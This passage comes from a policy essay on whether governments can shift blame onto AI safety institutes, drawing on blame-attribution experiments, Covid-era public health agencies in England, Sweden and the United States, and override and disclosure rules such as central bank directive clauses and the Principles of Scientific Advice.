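Later studies differ on whether using private contractors reduces blame. In *A cross‐cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the West, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out reduced blame, though generally less in East Asia. In *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, Marvel and Girth (2015) found only mixed support for the idea that politicians receive less blame when there are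 more steps between them and the people doing the work. A government that hired private auditors to test AI models could not count on them to protect it from blame.

A recent study of banking shows the risk of relying on a single result. In *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations*, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) asked 1,724 people in Germany to choose between pairs of imaginary parties whose records varied at random. Governing parties lost 18% of their support if taxpayers had rescued a bank, but regained 11% if the European Union was involved in supervising banks. The shift was larger, at 22%, among people who did not know that Germany has its own independent bank regulator. Yet in a draft from three months earlier, *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (2025), the same researchers reported that the loss was worse when the EU dominated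 supervision. Both versions have 1,724 participants, so the difference probably comes from the analysis.

### Blame after real reforms

Experiments can show that blame moves when people have just read who was in charge, but outside the laboratory people may never find out. Mortensen (2013), in *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects*, studied more than 1,200 newspaper articles from before and after Norway's 2002 hospital reform, in which the state took over the hospitals from the counties and ran them through separate enterprises. Newspapers attributed less blame to central government after the reform, even though it now owned the hospitals. The drop was substantial but delayed, so a minister who creates a new agency just before a scandal may get little protection from it. This is one reform in one country, so other changes in those years could explain part of the result.

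Agencies can also blame ministers. *Agencification and Blame Shifting* (Mortensen, 2016) used the transformation of Denmark's national railway company between 1995 and 2007 to study whether managers of a more independent body become more willing to respond to public criticism by blaming politicians. This matters for AI safety institutes because ministers take a greater risk when they blame a director who can answer back in public. They face little of that risk with AISI, whose staff are civil servants and speak for their ministers when they appear before MPs.

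Some blame shifting is sincere. In a survey experiment by Schönhage, 1,073 Norwegian local politicians held school staff mainly responsible for school results, whether the results were good or bad. Politicians who only wanted to avoid blame would have taken credit for the good results. Ministers may likewise believe that testers are at fault for failing to foresee an AI accident.

### When the blame comes back

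Hood calls it blame reversion when the public sees through a delegation and blames the politician anyway. Ministers invite it by visibly keeping control, as when politicians managed Normaltown's repairs themselves. Keeping the decision and delegating only the bad news is even riskier. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting blame*, either the person who had made an unfair decision or a spokesperson announced it. When blame could be shifted, listeners punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson gave the news. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while deciders tended to explain why the decision was necessary, and listeners seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. A minister who has already decided to approve a model and sends the institute's director to announce it could harm them both.

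Earlier interference in the institute's work should also weaken the minister's excuse, but perhaps not by much. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Lucas Coffman in which a player could take money from a go-between, who then had less to share with a recipient. An observer saw every move and could punish the player, yet even players who took everything from the go-between received less punishment than players who directly kept money from the recipient.

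In politics, unlike in Coffman's game, opponents and reporters gain from reminding the public of what ministers did. If the American institute misses a serious danger, Democrats in Congress will surely mention the order to stop publishing and the plan to move its senior officials to the White House. But if a minister's interference stays secret, the minister can still use the institute as a shield.

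Delegation may also fail to move the blame because people expect government to prevent every serious crisis. *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control* (2025) surveyed 1,652 Swiss citizens about crises that private companies had caused through mismanagement. People blamed public institutions if they strongly believed that the institutions had helped to cause the crises and could have controlled them. Their expectations of what government ought to prevent strongly influenced blame, but how well the institutions accounted for themselves made no difference. An accident with a company's AI model would be this kind of crisis, and voters who see AISI and the Cabinet Office simply as "the government" won't care which of them failed.

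The system of government matters too. Sadeh and colleagues cite research by Sara Hobolt and others which found that voters care less about which institution did what than about whether there is a single party they can reward or punish. One party normally governs Britain alone, so British ministers may find it harder to shift blame than ministers in a coalition.

### Which institutes make easy scapegoats

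A well-known institute with no power to block a release should be an easy scapegoat for a minister. In the Zurich experiment, participants who wanted the unfair split took a risk by delegating the choice, because about 60% of their partners chose the fair one. A minister takes no such risk with an institute that can only advise, and Hill's participants blamed legislators less even when the agency had no power.

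The institute's name makes it easier to blame. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* reports survey experiments in which 1,105 American adults considered failures in federal loans to small businesses and in inspections by the Department of Agriculture. When they could identify a responsible administrator, they tended to blame the incumbent politician less and were more willing to vote for them. After a disaster involving AI and security, most people who hear of an "AI Security Institute" for the first time will assume that preventing the disaster was its job. Few will know that the founding paper gave it no responsibility for releases.

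A minister could add to the impression by ordering an inquiry. James and colleagues cite research by Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan showing that inquiries ordered by British ministers have, in some circumstances, moved blame from ministers to agencies.

Legal insulation would let ministers blame an institute more believably. According to Sadeh and colleagues, newspapers shift more blame to the EU when governments delegate to a body that stands above them than when they delegate to one they run jointly. A minister can more easily disown a director's mistakes if the minister cannot appoint or instruct the director. Advocates of legal insulation should count this as a drawback, but it also strengthens their argument for combining a fixed term with a right to publish, so that the director can reply to the blame.

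An institute whose advice is public and dated should be hard to scapegoat. Suppose the public again thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model will get into hospitals. On 3 March the institute publishes a clear warning, and the chance falls to 10%. On 10 April the minister buys the model anyway. By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, the institute reduced the probability and the minister is responsible for the whole increase. If the warning had stayed confidential, nobody outside could have known this. The June 2026 pause in reports therefore made the American institute easier to blame for whatever happened next, whether or not anyone intended that.

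Publishing protects an institute from blame only if it gave a clear warning beforehand. Southwood's 1989 report on mad cow disease was public, but it was mostly reassuring, and scientists still took much of the blame. *Public accountability beyond institutional control* also suggests that a good explanation after the event does little to help.

This kind of protection could tempt testers to warn about everything, and people would soon stop listening. An institute could guard against this by attaching a rough probability to each warning. Outsiders could then count how many of its "one in ten" dangers came true and eventually see whether it was exaggerating or understating the risks.

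### Does wanting cover make a government protect the institute?

An institute can give a government cover only if people believe it, so a government that wants cover has some reason to protect the institute's credibility. That reason is strongest when the news is good. James and colleagues report that people find good news about a government agency's performance less credible from the agency itself than from a more independent source, but they found no such difference for bad news. If the same holds for AI, a minister who wants to reassure people that a model is safe needs an institute that looks independent, but one who wants to frighten them about a foreign model does not.

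Even a minister who wants to reassure people may not protect the institute for long. Suppose having a credible institute is worth 1 point a year to the minister, and distorting one finding is worth 2 points immediately because it lets a large contract go ahead. If people find out, the institute loses its credibility for good. As in the inflation model, let q be the weight the minister gives to each year compared with the year before. The future value of a credible institute is then q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q).

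| q | Future value of credibility | Expected loss if exposure is certain | Expected loss if the chance of exposure is one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The minister bends the finding whenever the expected loss is less than 2. If exposure is certain, only a minister with a q below two thirds bends it. If the chance of exposure is one in five, even a minister with a q of 0.9 bends it.

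Many ministers have a low q. A minister with an even chance of losing the job each year has a q of 0.5 at most, and Britain has had three prime ministers since AISI opened in November 2023. Ministers who inherit an institute also haven't helped build its reputation, which makes it easier for them to sacrifice. Parties and civil servants stay longer and may restrain an impatient minister, but only if they know what the minister is doing. Nobody can make ministers patient, so it is more practical to raise the chance of exposure, for example by publishing full reports and letting other evaluators test the same model.

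The events of 2026 fit these predictions only loosely. Andy Burnham's office published the AISI directors' letter in full, including its caveats. A government that valued AISI's credibility would do that, but so would one with nothing to hide. The American administration restricted Mythos and Fable without citing CAISI's tests, so it apparently felt no need to use expert findings as political cover. A government that feels no such need lacks this reason to protect the experts.

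Ministers who want an institute to give them political cover may also be less likely to scapegoat it, because they cannot easily cite its testers as authorities after calling them incompetent. That protection ends when the government no longer expects to need the institute. Ministers who are about to replace a body, as British ministers did with Public Health England during the pandemic, lose little by blaming it first.

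## What happened to public health agencies that stood in front of ministers?

In 2020 governments made very unpopular decisions, usually with public health experts beside them, and later had to answer for the deaths from Covid-19. England, Sweden and the United States had given their public health agencies very different legal positions, so comparing their records is a rough test of whether the findings of the blame experiments hold outside the laboratory.

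### England: an agency inside a ministry

Public Health England (PHE) had very little formal independence. According to the Health Foundation's *Abolition of Public Health England*, PHE was an executive agency of the health department from 2013, with duties ranging from preventing illness to responding to emergencies. Its framework agreement with the department left it free to publish and speak about the evidence, but no Act of Parliament guaranteed that freedom.

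Public Health England's medical director appeared at some of the daily Downing Street press conferences in 2020. More often, Boris Johnson or another minister stood between Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and said that the government was "following the science". Outsiders could not check this because the government did not publish the membership of its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) until early May, or its minutes until the end of that month. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2023 that he had welcomed the slogan at first but soon came to see it as a millstone.

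Several bodies shared responsibility for what went wrong. Weale, Hunter and colleagues (2023), in *Public health by organizational fix?*, traced the division through parliamentary, audit and court findings:

| Matter | PHE's part | Others' part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for the virus | Devised a test quickly, but could run only 400 to 500 a day in late January 2020 | The health department took over in mid-March, and a new service, Test and Trace, in May |
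| Pandemic planning | Led a 2016 exercise that assumed a disease like flu | Most British experts shared the assumption |
| Moving hospital patients into care homes | Issued guidance that ignored infection without symptoms, which the High Court found unlawful | The health secretary was also responsible for the guidance |

PHE did fail on testing. Two Commons committees found in 2021 that the centralised testing system had rebuffed offers of help from university laboratories. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, told them that Whitty and Vallance had warned him in April 2020 not to trust PHE with expanding testing, though his evidence is second-hand and he had helped to replace PHE. PHE also had few resources for the expansion. The National Audit Office had found it 12% short of staff in 2013, and its budget fell by nearly £100 million between its first and second full years.

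On 16 August 2020 the Sunday Telegraph reported that ministers would abolish Public Health England (PHE), which surprised its staff. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, confirmed it two days later. That day, *A message from Duncan Selbie* (Selbie, 2020) told staff that this was "a sensible moment for me to stand aside" as chief executive. A professor quoted in Miller's *Public Health England* said newspapers and politicians had been blaming PHE for failures since early July. Critics said the agency had been "found guilty without a trial", according to Social Care Today's *Hancock confirms public health changes* (2020).

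Hancock justified abolishing PHE by saying it was brilliant at science but could not work at scale. Weale and colleagues take this seriously, since it was odd to keep two bodies doing related work once ministers had set up Test and Trace. They also warn that the abolition does not by itself prove scapegoating, because ministers could have had other reasons for it.

But the merger does not explain why Hancock acted in the middle of a pandemic and before any inquiry. By then his own department had controlled testing strategy for five months. Test and Trace, which eventually received £37 billion over two years, more than 60 times PHE's budget over the same length of time, was also returning results too slowly. Its head, Dido Harding, became interim chair of the body that replaced PHE. The Financial Times reported that the government then paid the consultants McKinsey more than half a million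 pounds to settle the new body's "vision, purpose and narrative", so ministers seem to have decided to abolish PHE before they knew what they wanted in its place. In effect, the decision at least partly made PHE a scapegoat, since it alone was penalised for faults it shared with others, though nobody has proved that Hancock intended this.

Ministers also split up PHE's work, moving its programmes on obesity, alcohol and other causes of ill health to an office inside the health department. Weale and colleagues suggest that Conservative ministers may have wanted this work under closer political control because some disliked "nanny state" policies, but say the idea needs more research. The Food Standards Agency had lost its nutrition work in much the same way.

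Blame spread from Public Health England (PHE) to ministers. The Commons committees called the slow start to lockdown one of the worst public health failures in British history, and said that scientific advisers had proposed the approach and ministers had adopted it. In November 2025 the Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, and heavily criticised Johnson and his government. PHE's weak independence made it harder for ministers to escape blame. Weale and colleagues point out that the health department shared legal liability for the care home guidance because PHE was part of the department.

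People seem to have judged ministers and scientists separately. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell in England in May 2020, after the news that Cummings had travelled during lockdown, but not in Scotland or Wales. In Ipsos's yearly poll on trust in professions, about four in five Britons still trusted scientists to tell the truth that year, and fewer than one in five trusted politicians. PHE did not last long enough after August 2020 for anyone to learn much about its standing.

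### Sweden: an agency that ministers could not instruct

Sweden's constitution forbids ministers to tell an agency how to decide a particular case that concerns a citizen, a local authority or the application of a law. The government collectively appoints the heads of agencies and sets their budgets and general instructions, but Swedes regard an individual minister who gives an agency orders as breaking the rules. The Public Health Agency therefore had far more formal independence than Public Health England.

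The agency also handled most of the public communication. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, led its frequent press conferences and became the face of a policy that relied more on advice than on orders and kept schools open for younger children. Ministers could have imposed stricter rules against the agency's advice, but in the spring of 2020 they mostly enacted what it proposed, such as a ban on public gatherings of more than 50 people.

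Sweden had many more deaths per capita that spring than Norway or Finland. In the summer the government appointed a Corona Commission under Mats Melin, a former judge. The commission's first report, in December 2020, dealt with deaths among old people in care. It held the government and its predecessors ultimately responsible for weaknesses in the care system, which they had known about. On the same day the prime minister, Stefan Löfven, said that most people in the profession had not seen such a large second wave coming, which was probably true but also shifted some of the blame to them.

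In its final report, in February 2022, the commission concluded that the government had relied too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency's assessments and should have taken the lead from the start. Responsibility for those assessments ultimately rested with one person, the agency's director-general, which the commission considered unsatisfactory in a serious crisis. The commission judged the reliance on voluntary measures fundamentally correct, but found that the country should have acted earlier and more forcefully in the first weeks and that the agency should have recommended face masks indoors.

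The finding on masks complicates the case for legal insulation. Sweden's public health agency made the error without political pressure, and ministers were badly placed to notice it because they had got used to deferring to the agency. The constitution protected the experts but did not provide the government with a second opinion.

The share of Swedes who trusted the agency fell from about two thirds in October 2020 to about half in December, according to Ipsos polls for the newspaper Dagens Nyheter. Its policy, which had seemed calm in summer, began to seem complacent during the second wave. By December the government had begun to act more visibly, and in November it had cut the limit on public gatherings to eight people. But no minister abolished the agency or dismissed Tegnell, who left in 2022. Sweden's excess deaths over 2020 and 2021 combined were among the lowest in Europe, which made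 its experts easier to defend.

### The United States in 2020

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its director at will. On 25 February 2020 a senior CDC scientist, Nancy Messonnier, warned reporters that the new coronavirus would spread in America and might severely disrupt daily life. President Trump was furious, and the White House took over the public briefings. From early March until late May the CDC gave no regular briefings of its own.

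That summer political appointees turned their attention to the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, in which its scientists publish their findings. Paul Alexander, an adviser to the department's chief spokesman, accused the CDC of writing "hit pieces on the administration" and wanted to review reports before publication. In 2022 a Democratic-led House subcommittee counted at least 19 reports that officials had tried to alter, delay or block. The publication's editor had told the subcommittee that she was instructed to delete one of Alexander's emails. Robert Redfield, the director at the time, maintained that nobody had compromised the reports' scientific integrity.

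Officials could also publish advice under the CDC's name without its scientists' agreement. In August 2020 the CDC's website began to advise that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test, even after close contact with an infected person. The New York Times reported that the health department had written the text and posted it over the scientists' objections. Until the CDC reversed the advice in September, readers had no way to tell whose it was.

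### The dismissals of 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, became health secretary in February 2025. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who recommend vaccines. Most insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends once the CDC adopts its recommendations. In September Kennedy told senators that he had "de-politicized" a panel riddled with conflicts of interest, according to Rev's transcript, *RFK Jr. Senate Finance Committee Hearing*. Senators replied that he had put vaccine critics on the panel.

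Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, became CDC director on 31 July. She was the first director to need Senate confirmation, under a new law, and she lasted 29 days. *Testimony from Dr. Susan Coller Monarez* (Monarez, 2025), her written statement to a Senate committee, describes three weeks of tightening control. On 19 August, Kennedy's office told her that she needed her political staff's approval for policy and personnel decisions. On 25 August, she wrote, Kennedy demanded that she commit in advance to every recommendation the new panel would make and dismiss career vaccine officials without cause, or else resign. She refused, and the administration fired her within days.

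Kennedy told the Finance Committee that he had never asked Monarez to approve recommendations in advance, that other people had been present at all their meetings, and that she was lying. He said he fired her because he had asked whether she was trustworthy and she had said no, according to *In heated Senate committee meeting, RFK Jr says fired CDC chief lied*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Monarez wrote that Kennedy had told her he could not trust her, and that she had replied he could fire her if he believed that.

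Monarez's account is more convincing, because Kennedy's requires a new director to have volunteered that she was dishonest. Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, supported Monarez's wider complaint and testified beside her that the agency had been "reduced to a rubber stamp", according to CIDRAP's *Fired CDC director describes pressure from Kennedy over vaccines*. But no document or recording of the 25 August meeting has settled the matter. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the committee that heard Monarez, said the committee had asked the department for records about her dismissal and had not received them, CBS News reported.

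Kennedy also justified the shake-up by telling the senators that the people at the CDC who "closed our schools" during the pandemic would be leaving. But governors and local officials closed the schools, beginning in March 2020, when Trump was president. The CDC could only give guidance. Kennedy's complaint that a teachers' union had influenced that guidance was better founded. He exaggerated when he said the union wrote the order, but emails released in 2021 showed that the CDC, by then under President Biden, had adopted some of the union's wording.

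Later in the hearing, Senator Michael Bennet asked whether children would lose vaccines, and Kennedy answered that the vaccine committee, ACIP, "is an independent panel". He had chosen its members himself less than three months earlier. This is a clear example of political cover, because the panel's reputation came from the experts he had dismissed.

Senate confirmation did not keep Monarez in office or stop Kennedy from making his deputy, Jim O'Neill, acting director. It did give her a committee that knew her and wanted to hear her account. The CDC went almost a year without a confirmed head, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026). In January 2026, under O'Neill, it announced a childhood vaccine schedule that routinely covers 11 diseases, down from 17 before October 2025. A federal judge in Boston temporarily blocked the changes in March. The Senate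 confirmed Schwartz in August by 51 votes to 44. Scripps News' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as new CDC director* (2026) described the agency she was to lead as "beleaguered by political meddling and low morale".

### Trust in the CDC, by party

Six years before its January 2026 poll, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans had trusted the CDC, the president of the health research organisation KFF said in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. In Gallup's series, the share of Republicans who thought the agency was doing an excellent or good job then collapsed from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, as Adkins (2026), in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, reports. The share among all adults fell from 64% to 40% and stayed there until 2024. Democrats deserted the agency after Kennedy took over:

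| Question | Period | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the CDC doing an excellent or good job? (Gallup) | 2024 to September 2026 | 40% to 26% | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% |
| Do you trust its health recommendations? (Harvard and de Beaumont) | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 77% to 50% | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
| Do you trust it for reliable vaccine information? (KFF) | January 2026 | 47% | 55% | 43% |

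The second row comes from *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, and the third from KFF (2026). The levels differ because the surveys asked different questions. Republicans who trust the CDC on health in general may still doubt it on vaccines. Gallup put its CDC question to only about 600 people, so its figure for each party could be off by seven or eight points, but the swings are much larger than that.

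Kennedy promised that the new vaccine schedule would rebuild trust. KFF found that, among people who had heard of it, 53% trusted the health agencies less because of it and 14% trusted them more. Over two years of Gallup polls, the CDC lost 45 points among Democrats and gained 13 among Republicans. When a government captures an expert body, the body seems to lose more trust among the government's opponents than it gains among its supporters.

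KFF also asked adults how confident they were that federal health agencies act without interference from outside interests, which is close to the definition of credibility used for AI safety institutes. Only 34% had at least some confidence, and the share was 33% even among Republicans, whose party controlled those agencies.

Some of the latest decline reflects a general mood. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year*, found that ratings of most cabinet departments had fallen, with Defense, State and Justice at new lows. But 58% of Gallup's respondents still rated the Postal Service positively, and 53% rated NASA positively. Newhouse (2026), in *Fewer Americans think ICE or the CDC is doing a good job*, reports that most agencies in Pew and Gallup surveys did reasonably well. That November, Schwartz described CDC staff morale as being at an "all-time low".

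Many people have turned to other experts. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports a March 2026 Axios/Ipsos poll in which 35% trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics more than the CDC on childhood vaccines and 8% trusted the CDC more. In the Harvard poll, 66% still trusted their state's health agency and 70% their local one, although both figures had fallen. Proponents of having several AI evaluators can cite this as support, since a parent who stopped trusting the CDC could still get a recommendation from another source.

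### Testing the predictions about blame

Four predictions from the research on delegation fit the three countries' records unevenly, as one would expect given the countries' many other differences.

| Prediction | England | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known body can take blame for decisions it did not make | Yes, PHE for testing after March 2020 | Hardly tested, since the agency shaped the decisions | Yes, the CDC for closing schools |
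| Blame returns to politicians who visibly keep control | Yes, through the Inquiry | Partly, for not taking control | Unclear |
| Legal separation makes it easier to disown the experts | Fits: weak separation, liability shared | Not with the commission | Hardly tested, with little separation |
| Politicians protect experts whose credibility they need | Yes for Whitty and Vallance, no for PHE | Largely yes | No |

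The last row is the most useful for an institute. In the same summer, British ministers kept Whitty and Vallance, who lent them authority at press conferences, and abolished PHE, which lent them little in public. This may be a coincidence, because PHE had failed at a large practical task and the two advisers had no such task. But it fits the idea that experts are protected for as long as they give ministers political cover. Kennedy's case shows the limit of this idea, because he could keep the committee's name and replace all its members.

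Sweden is some evidence against the third prediction, because ministers there had the best legal excuse of the three governments and the commission still criticised them for relying on it. But a commission of specialists may be harder to fool than voters. The research on delegation mostly measures immediate reactions, whereas the official findings on the decisions of spring 2020 came out between December 2020 and November 2025.

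### How far the comparison reaches

These agencies ran services and issued guidance, while AI safety institutes mostly test and report, which gives ministers fewer failures to point to. PHE's laboratories could be too slow, and people noticed when they couldn't get a test. AISI's nearest equivalent is its own testing, which went wrong in July 2026.

The CDC's advice also affected everyone's daily life. People wore masks, kept children at home or lost income, and judged the agency partly by that. Most readers of a report on a model's hacking skills don't have to do anything differently, so trust in an AI safety institute would probably swing less sharply between parties. The institute would also have fewer defenders. Parents and doctors objected when the CDC's vaccine advice changed, but few members of the public would miss an evaluation that CAISI never published.

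The two bodies also differ in legal power. Insurers' obligations follow the vaccine committee's recommendations, so a health secretary who wants to change policy has to take control of the committee. CAISSI's findings create no legal obligations, so officials have less reason to take control of it. If Congress ever made a model's release depend on tests like CAISSI's, officials would have more reason to replace the people who run them.

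Second opinions like those that helped American parents would also be scarcer for AI. Paediatricians can read the same published vaccine studies as the CDC, but few outsiders can test an unreleased model.

Other parts of the record carry over more directly because they did not depend on the agency running laboratories, clinics or other services. Alexander needed only a place in the chain of approval before publication to interfere with the CDC's weekly report, and officials in Washington already have such a place over the American institute. Monarez's dismissal and the string of acting directors could also happen at an agency that runs no services. CAISI lost Collin Burns and then Chris Fall, neither of whom had gone through a confirmation hearing, and no Senate committee was bound to ask why.

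## Can rules force interference into the open?

In 2020 Paul Alexander demanded by email that the CDC change its weekly report, and the public learned of it only through leaks and a House investigation. Some rules let officials overrule experts but require them to do so in writing and under their own names. Defenders of ministerial control have reason to support such rules, because voters need to know about an order to judge it.

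### Override clauses in central bank law

Canada adopted an override clause after a dispute in which nobody would take responsibility for monetary policy. In the late 1950s James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept money tight while unemployment rose, and ministers told Parliament that this was up to the Bank. Coyne criticised the government in speeches, and it criticised his policy. In May 1961 the government introduced a short bill declaring his post vacant (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, *Don't Take It for Granted*, 2025). Ministers also objected to his pension, which made their main reason for removing him harder to identify.

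Coyne (1961), in *Statement by J. E. Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada*, told a Senate committee that the dispute was about when a governor should resign early and what counts as a lack of "good behaviour", the legal ground for removal. The House of Commons passed the bill to remove him, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on condition that the law settle who was ultimately responsible, and in 1967 Parliament gave the finance minister the power to give the Bank public directions.

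New Zealand's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* gave its central bank one aim, stable prices, and let ministers replace that aim by order for up to a year at a time. The order cancelled the inflation target, and the minister and the governor then had 30 days to agree a new one. Britain's rule is stricter. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), lets ministers intervene only in "extreme economic circumstances". A Treasury minister told MPs at the time that the pound's forced exit from the European exchange rate system in 1992 would not have qualified, but that an event like the Gulf War might.

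| Law | Who may overrule the bank | What the government must disclose | How long the order lasts | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, since 1967 | Finance minister, with cabinet approval, after consulting the governor | The directive, at once, and to Parliament within 15 days if it is sitting | A period the directive must state | Never |
| New Zealand, 1989 | The Governor-General, on the finance minister's advice | The order, as soon as practicable, and to Parliament | Up to 12 months, renewable without limit | No known use |
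| Britain, 1998 | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | The order, which lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days | At most three months | Never |

Kronick and colleagues write that a Canadian minister must publish the government's reasons along with the directive, but the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) mentions only the directive. An institute's clause should require both, because voters can see from an order who gave it, but they need the reasons to judge whether the government deserves blame.

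The clauses may have gone unused because they deter ministers. According to MNI's *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy*, past Canadian governors signalled that they would resign if they received a directive. The Bank of England's *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives* quotes the historian Harold James on a much broader British power from 1946, which the Treasury never used either. James compares it to a nuclear weapon too terrifying to deploy, and says the Bank sometimes dared the Treasury to issue a directive. Governors are in a stronger position when they can respond to a private demand by insisting that it be put in writing.

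But ministers may also have pressed the Bank less openly. In 2021 Dominic Cummings told MPs that officials had discussed emergency powers to make the Bank buy government debt early in the pandemic. The chancellor denied that he or Treasury officials had attended meetings about using them, and the Bank's governor said he had heard no such discussion. The Bank then bought so much government debt that some investors suspected it was partly financing the government. The Bank insists that it acted only to control inflation, and the fact that the powers were never used does not show whether ministers pressed it to buy.

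Ministers can also interfere openly without using the clause. In New Zealand, a coalition that took office in 1996 had the inflation target widened from 0–2% to 0–3% and published the change. In September 2023, Canada's finance minister and three provincial premiers commented publicly on an interest rate decision.

A clause requiring officials to publish any order to stop a report can discourage bad orders while allowing good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gains 3 points by stopping a report and loses 5 if the public criticizes the decision. If a secret order has a 40% chance of leaking, the expected loss is 2 points, so the official gives the order. If the official has to publish the order, the loss is 5 points, and the report comes out. But if the report contains instructions for attacking hospitals, the official might lose only 1 point for stopping it, and can publish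 the order and go ahead. The clause doesn't deter officials who lose nothing by interfering openly, as when President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a weak jobs report.

### Making the clause the only route

An override clause is useful only if officials are barred from giving orders in any other way. In 1998 Britain replaced the Treasury's general power to direct the Bank of England on monetary policy with a narrow override power. No law protects AISI or the American institute from ordinary instructions, so if Parliament or Congress only added an override clause, officials would have no reason to use it.

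Kronick and colleagues want Canada's finance minister to put a motion before Parliament before issuing a directive to the Bank of Canada, so that opposition parties can question it and markets can react. They also considered leaving the directive power alone, abolishing it, and allowing its use only after the Bank has repeatedly missed its target. Without the power, the government could only dismiss the governor, who could fight that in court for months.

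Their preferred sequence would suit an AI safety institute less well than a central bank. If a report is about to reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards, a minister may have only hours to stop it. The British sequence, in which an order takes effect at once and lapses unless legislators approve it, fits that case better.

Under New Zealand's current law, the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*, the minister can tell the Bank to trade in foreign currency, but if the Bank thinks this conflicts with its main objective, it can give written notice that it does not intend to comply. An institute could have a similar right to refuse an order to change a finding, even if it had to obey an order to delay one.

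### Release dates and early sight

British government statisticians publish a calendar of releases a year ahead and normally confirm each exact date at least four weeks in advance. A minister who wanted to hold back a bad figure until after an election would have to miss a publicly announced date.

An AI safety institute cannot schedule its reports a year ahead because companies decide when to launch models. It could instead set a deadline for each report, such as 30 days after a major launch, and publish a notice explaining any missing report. But testers might then rush, or choose easy tests they were sure of finishing.

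Ministers who see results early have time to prepare a favourable story or press for changes. Some British officials and ministers used to see figures up to five days in advance. A 2008 order cut this to 24 hours for most official statistics, and the Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own figures in July 2017. Research by the economist Alexander Kurov and colleagues suggested that traders had been learning the numbers early, because the pound tended to move before releases in the direction the figures would justify. These early movements largely disappeared after July 2017.

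The American rule is looser. The president sees the monthly jobs report the evening before its release, and a federal directive bars officials from commenting until an hour after it is out. On 1 June 2018, Trump tweeted 69 minutes before the release that he was looking forward to the numbers. Investors correctly guessed that the numbers were good, and nobody faced a penalty.

An institute cannot ban everyone from seeing its AI evaluations early, because somebody has to check them for dangerous details before they are published. It could let security reviewers see the draft, record each change they request, and show ministers only the finished text, a day before publication. Such a record would have exposed the official who removed the "inflammatory" passages from the advice on beef in 1990.

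The UK Statistics Authority also publicly corrects British ministers after they misrepresent official figures. In September 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote a public letter to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, calling his claim about regaining £350 million a week after Brexit "a clear misuse of official statistics". The Authority cannot punish anyone, and Johnson went on defending the figure, but reporters could cite the letter whenever they heard the claim again.

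### The dismissal of David Nutt

In 2009 the psychiatrist David Nutt chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which British law requires ministers to consult. Ministers had recently moved cannabis into a class with heavier penalties, against the council's advice. In a lecture published that October, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and accused ministers of distorting the evidence. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him on 30 October.

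Johnson's reason was that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. This argument has some force, because ministers need to speak frankly to their advisers, and setting penalties is up to politicians. But Nutt had given an academic lecture on his own subject, and his ranking of harms was a scientific claim that Johnson did not need to refute to keep his policy. Seven members of the council had resigned by April 2010, so the government lost expertise it was legally required to seek.

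Scientists drafted rules to prevent a repeat, and in March 2010 the government published its own version, the Principles of Scientific Advice to Government. Several would suit an AI safety institute:

- Advisers may speak publicly about their advice even when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality, but must make clear in what capacity they are speaking.
- Ministers should explain decisions that go against the advice, and should represent the evidence accurately.
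- The government should publish scientific advice unless there is an overriding reason, such as national security or the risk of helping criminals.
- If the government makes advisers sign secrecy agreements, it should say so publicly and review them regularly.

The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules for ministers, tells them to have regard to these principles. No court or outside body enforces them. They seem to have helped in 2023, when ministers banned nitrous oxide under the main drugs law against the council's advice. The advice was public, so people could see that ministers had overruled the council.

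They did less to protect appointments, so ministers could keep critics off the council without having to dismiss them. In 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the council in protest at political vetting of its members, after ministers blocked a candidate who had criticised government policy.

The principles also exclude advisers who are civil servants, as AISI's staff are. The government could extend them to AISI without legislation.

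### Reasons, dissent and integrity policies

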